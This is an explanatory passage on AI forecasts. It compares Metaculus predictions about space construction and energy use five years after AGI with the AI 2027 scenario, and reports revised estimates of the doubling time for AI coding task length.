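In November 2025, the 46 forecasters on a 2024 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*, gave a probability of 0.3 percent. On a related question, forecasters gave a 0.8 percent chance that another spacecraft will have overtaken Voyager 1 by five years after AGI. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, robots travel through the Solar System about three years after AGI, so these forecasters considered something like that very unlikely even if AGI arrived.

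The figure deserves only modest weight. Few people answered, and nobody has a track record on events this strange, so the difference between 0.3 and 3 percent means little. The forecast period starts at AGI, which might come years before the vast superhuman workforce that Cotra describes. The forecast also predates all the AI progress of 2026.

On another Metaculus question, 28 forecasters predicted world energy use five years after AGI. Their median was 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, about 2.6 times the 2019 level, with a range from 243,000 to 967,000. That is close to Binder's estimate for electricity. The median forecaster seems to expect a large increase in energy use on Earth without much construction in space.

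The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has also revised its view of software progress. In early 2026 it reported that AI coding had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. One measure it tracks is the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5.

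Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an AI that can take over all coding. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80 percent reliability, and now thinks one year is enough. That removes about 1.6 doublings of task length, or six months at his new rate. The timeline for the rings of satellites depends far more on the industrial doubling time. Twenty doublings on the Moon take 20 years at one a year and less than seven years at one every four months.
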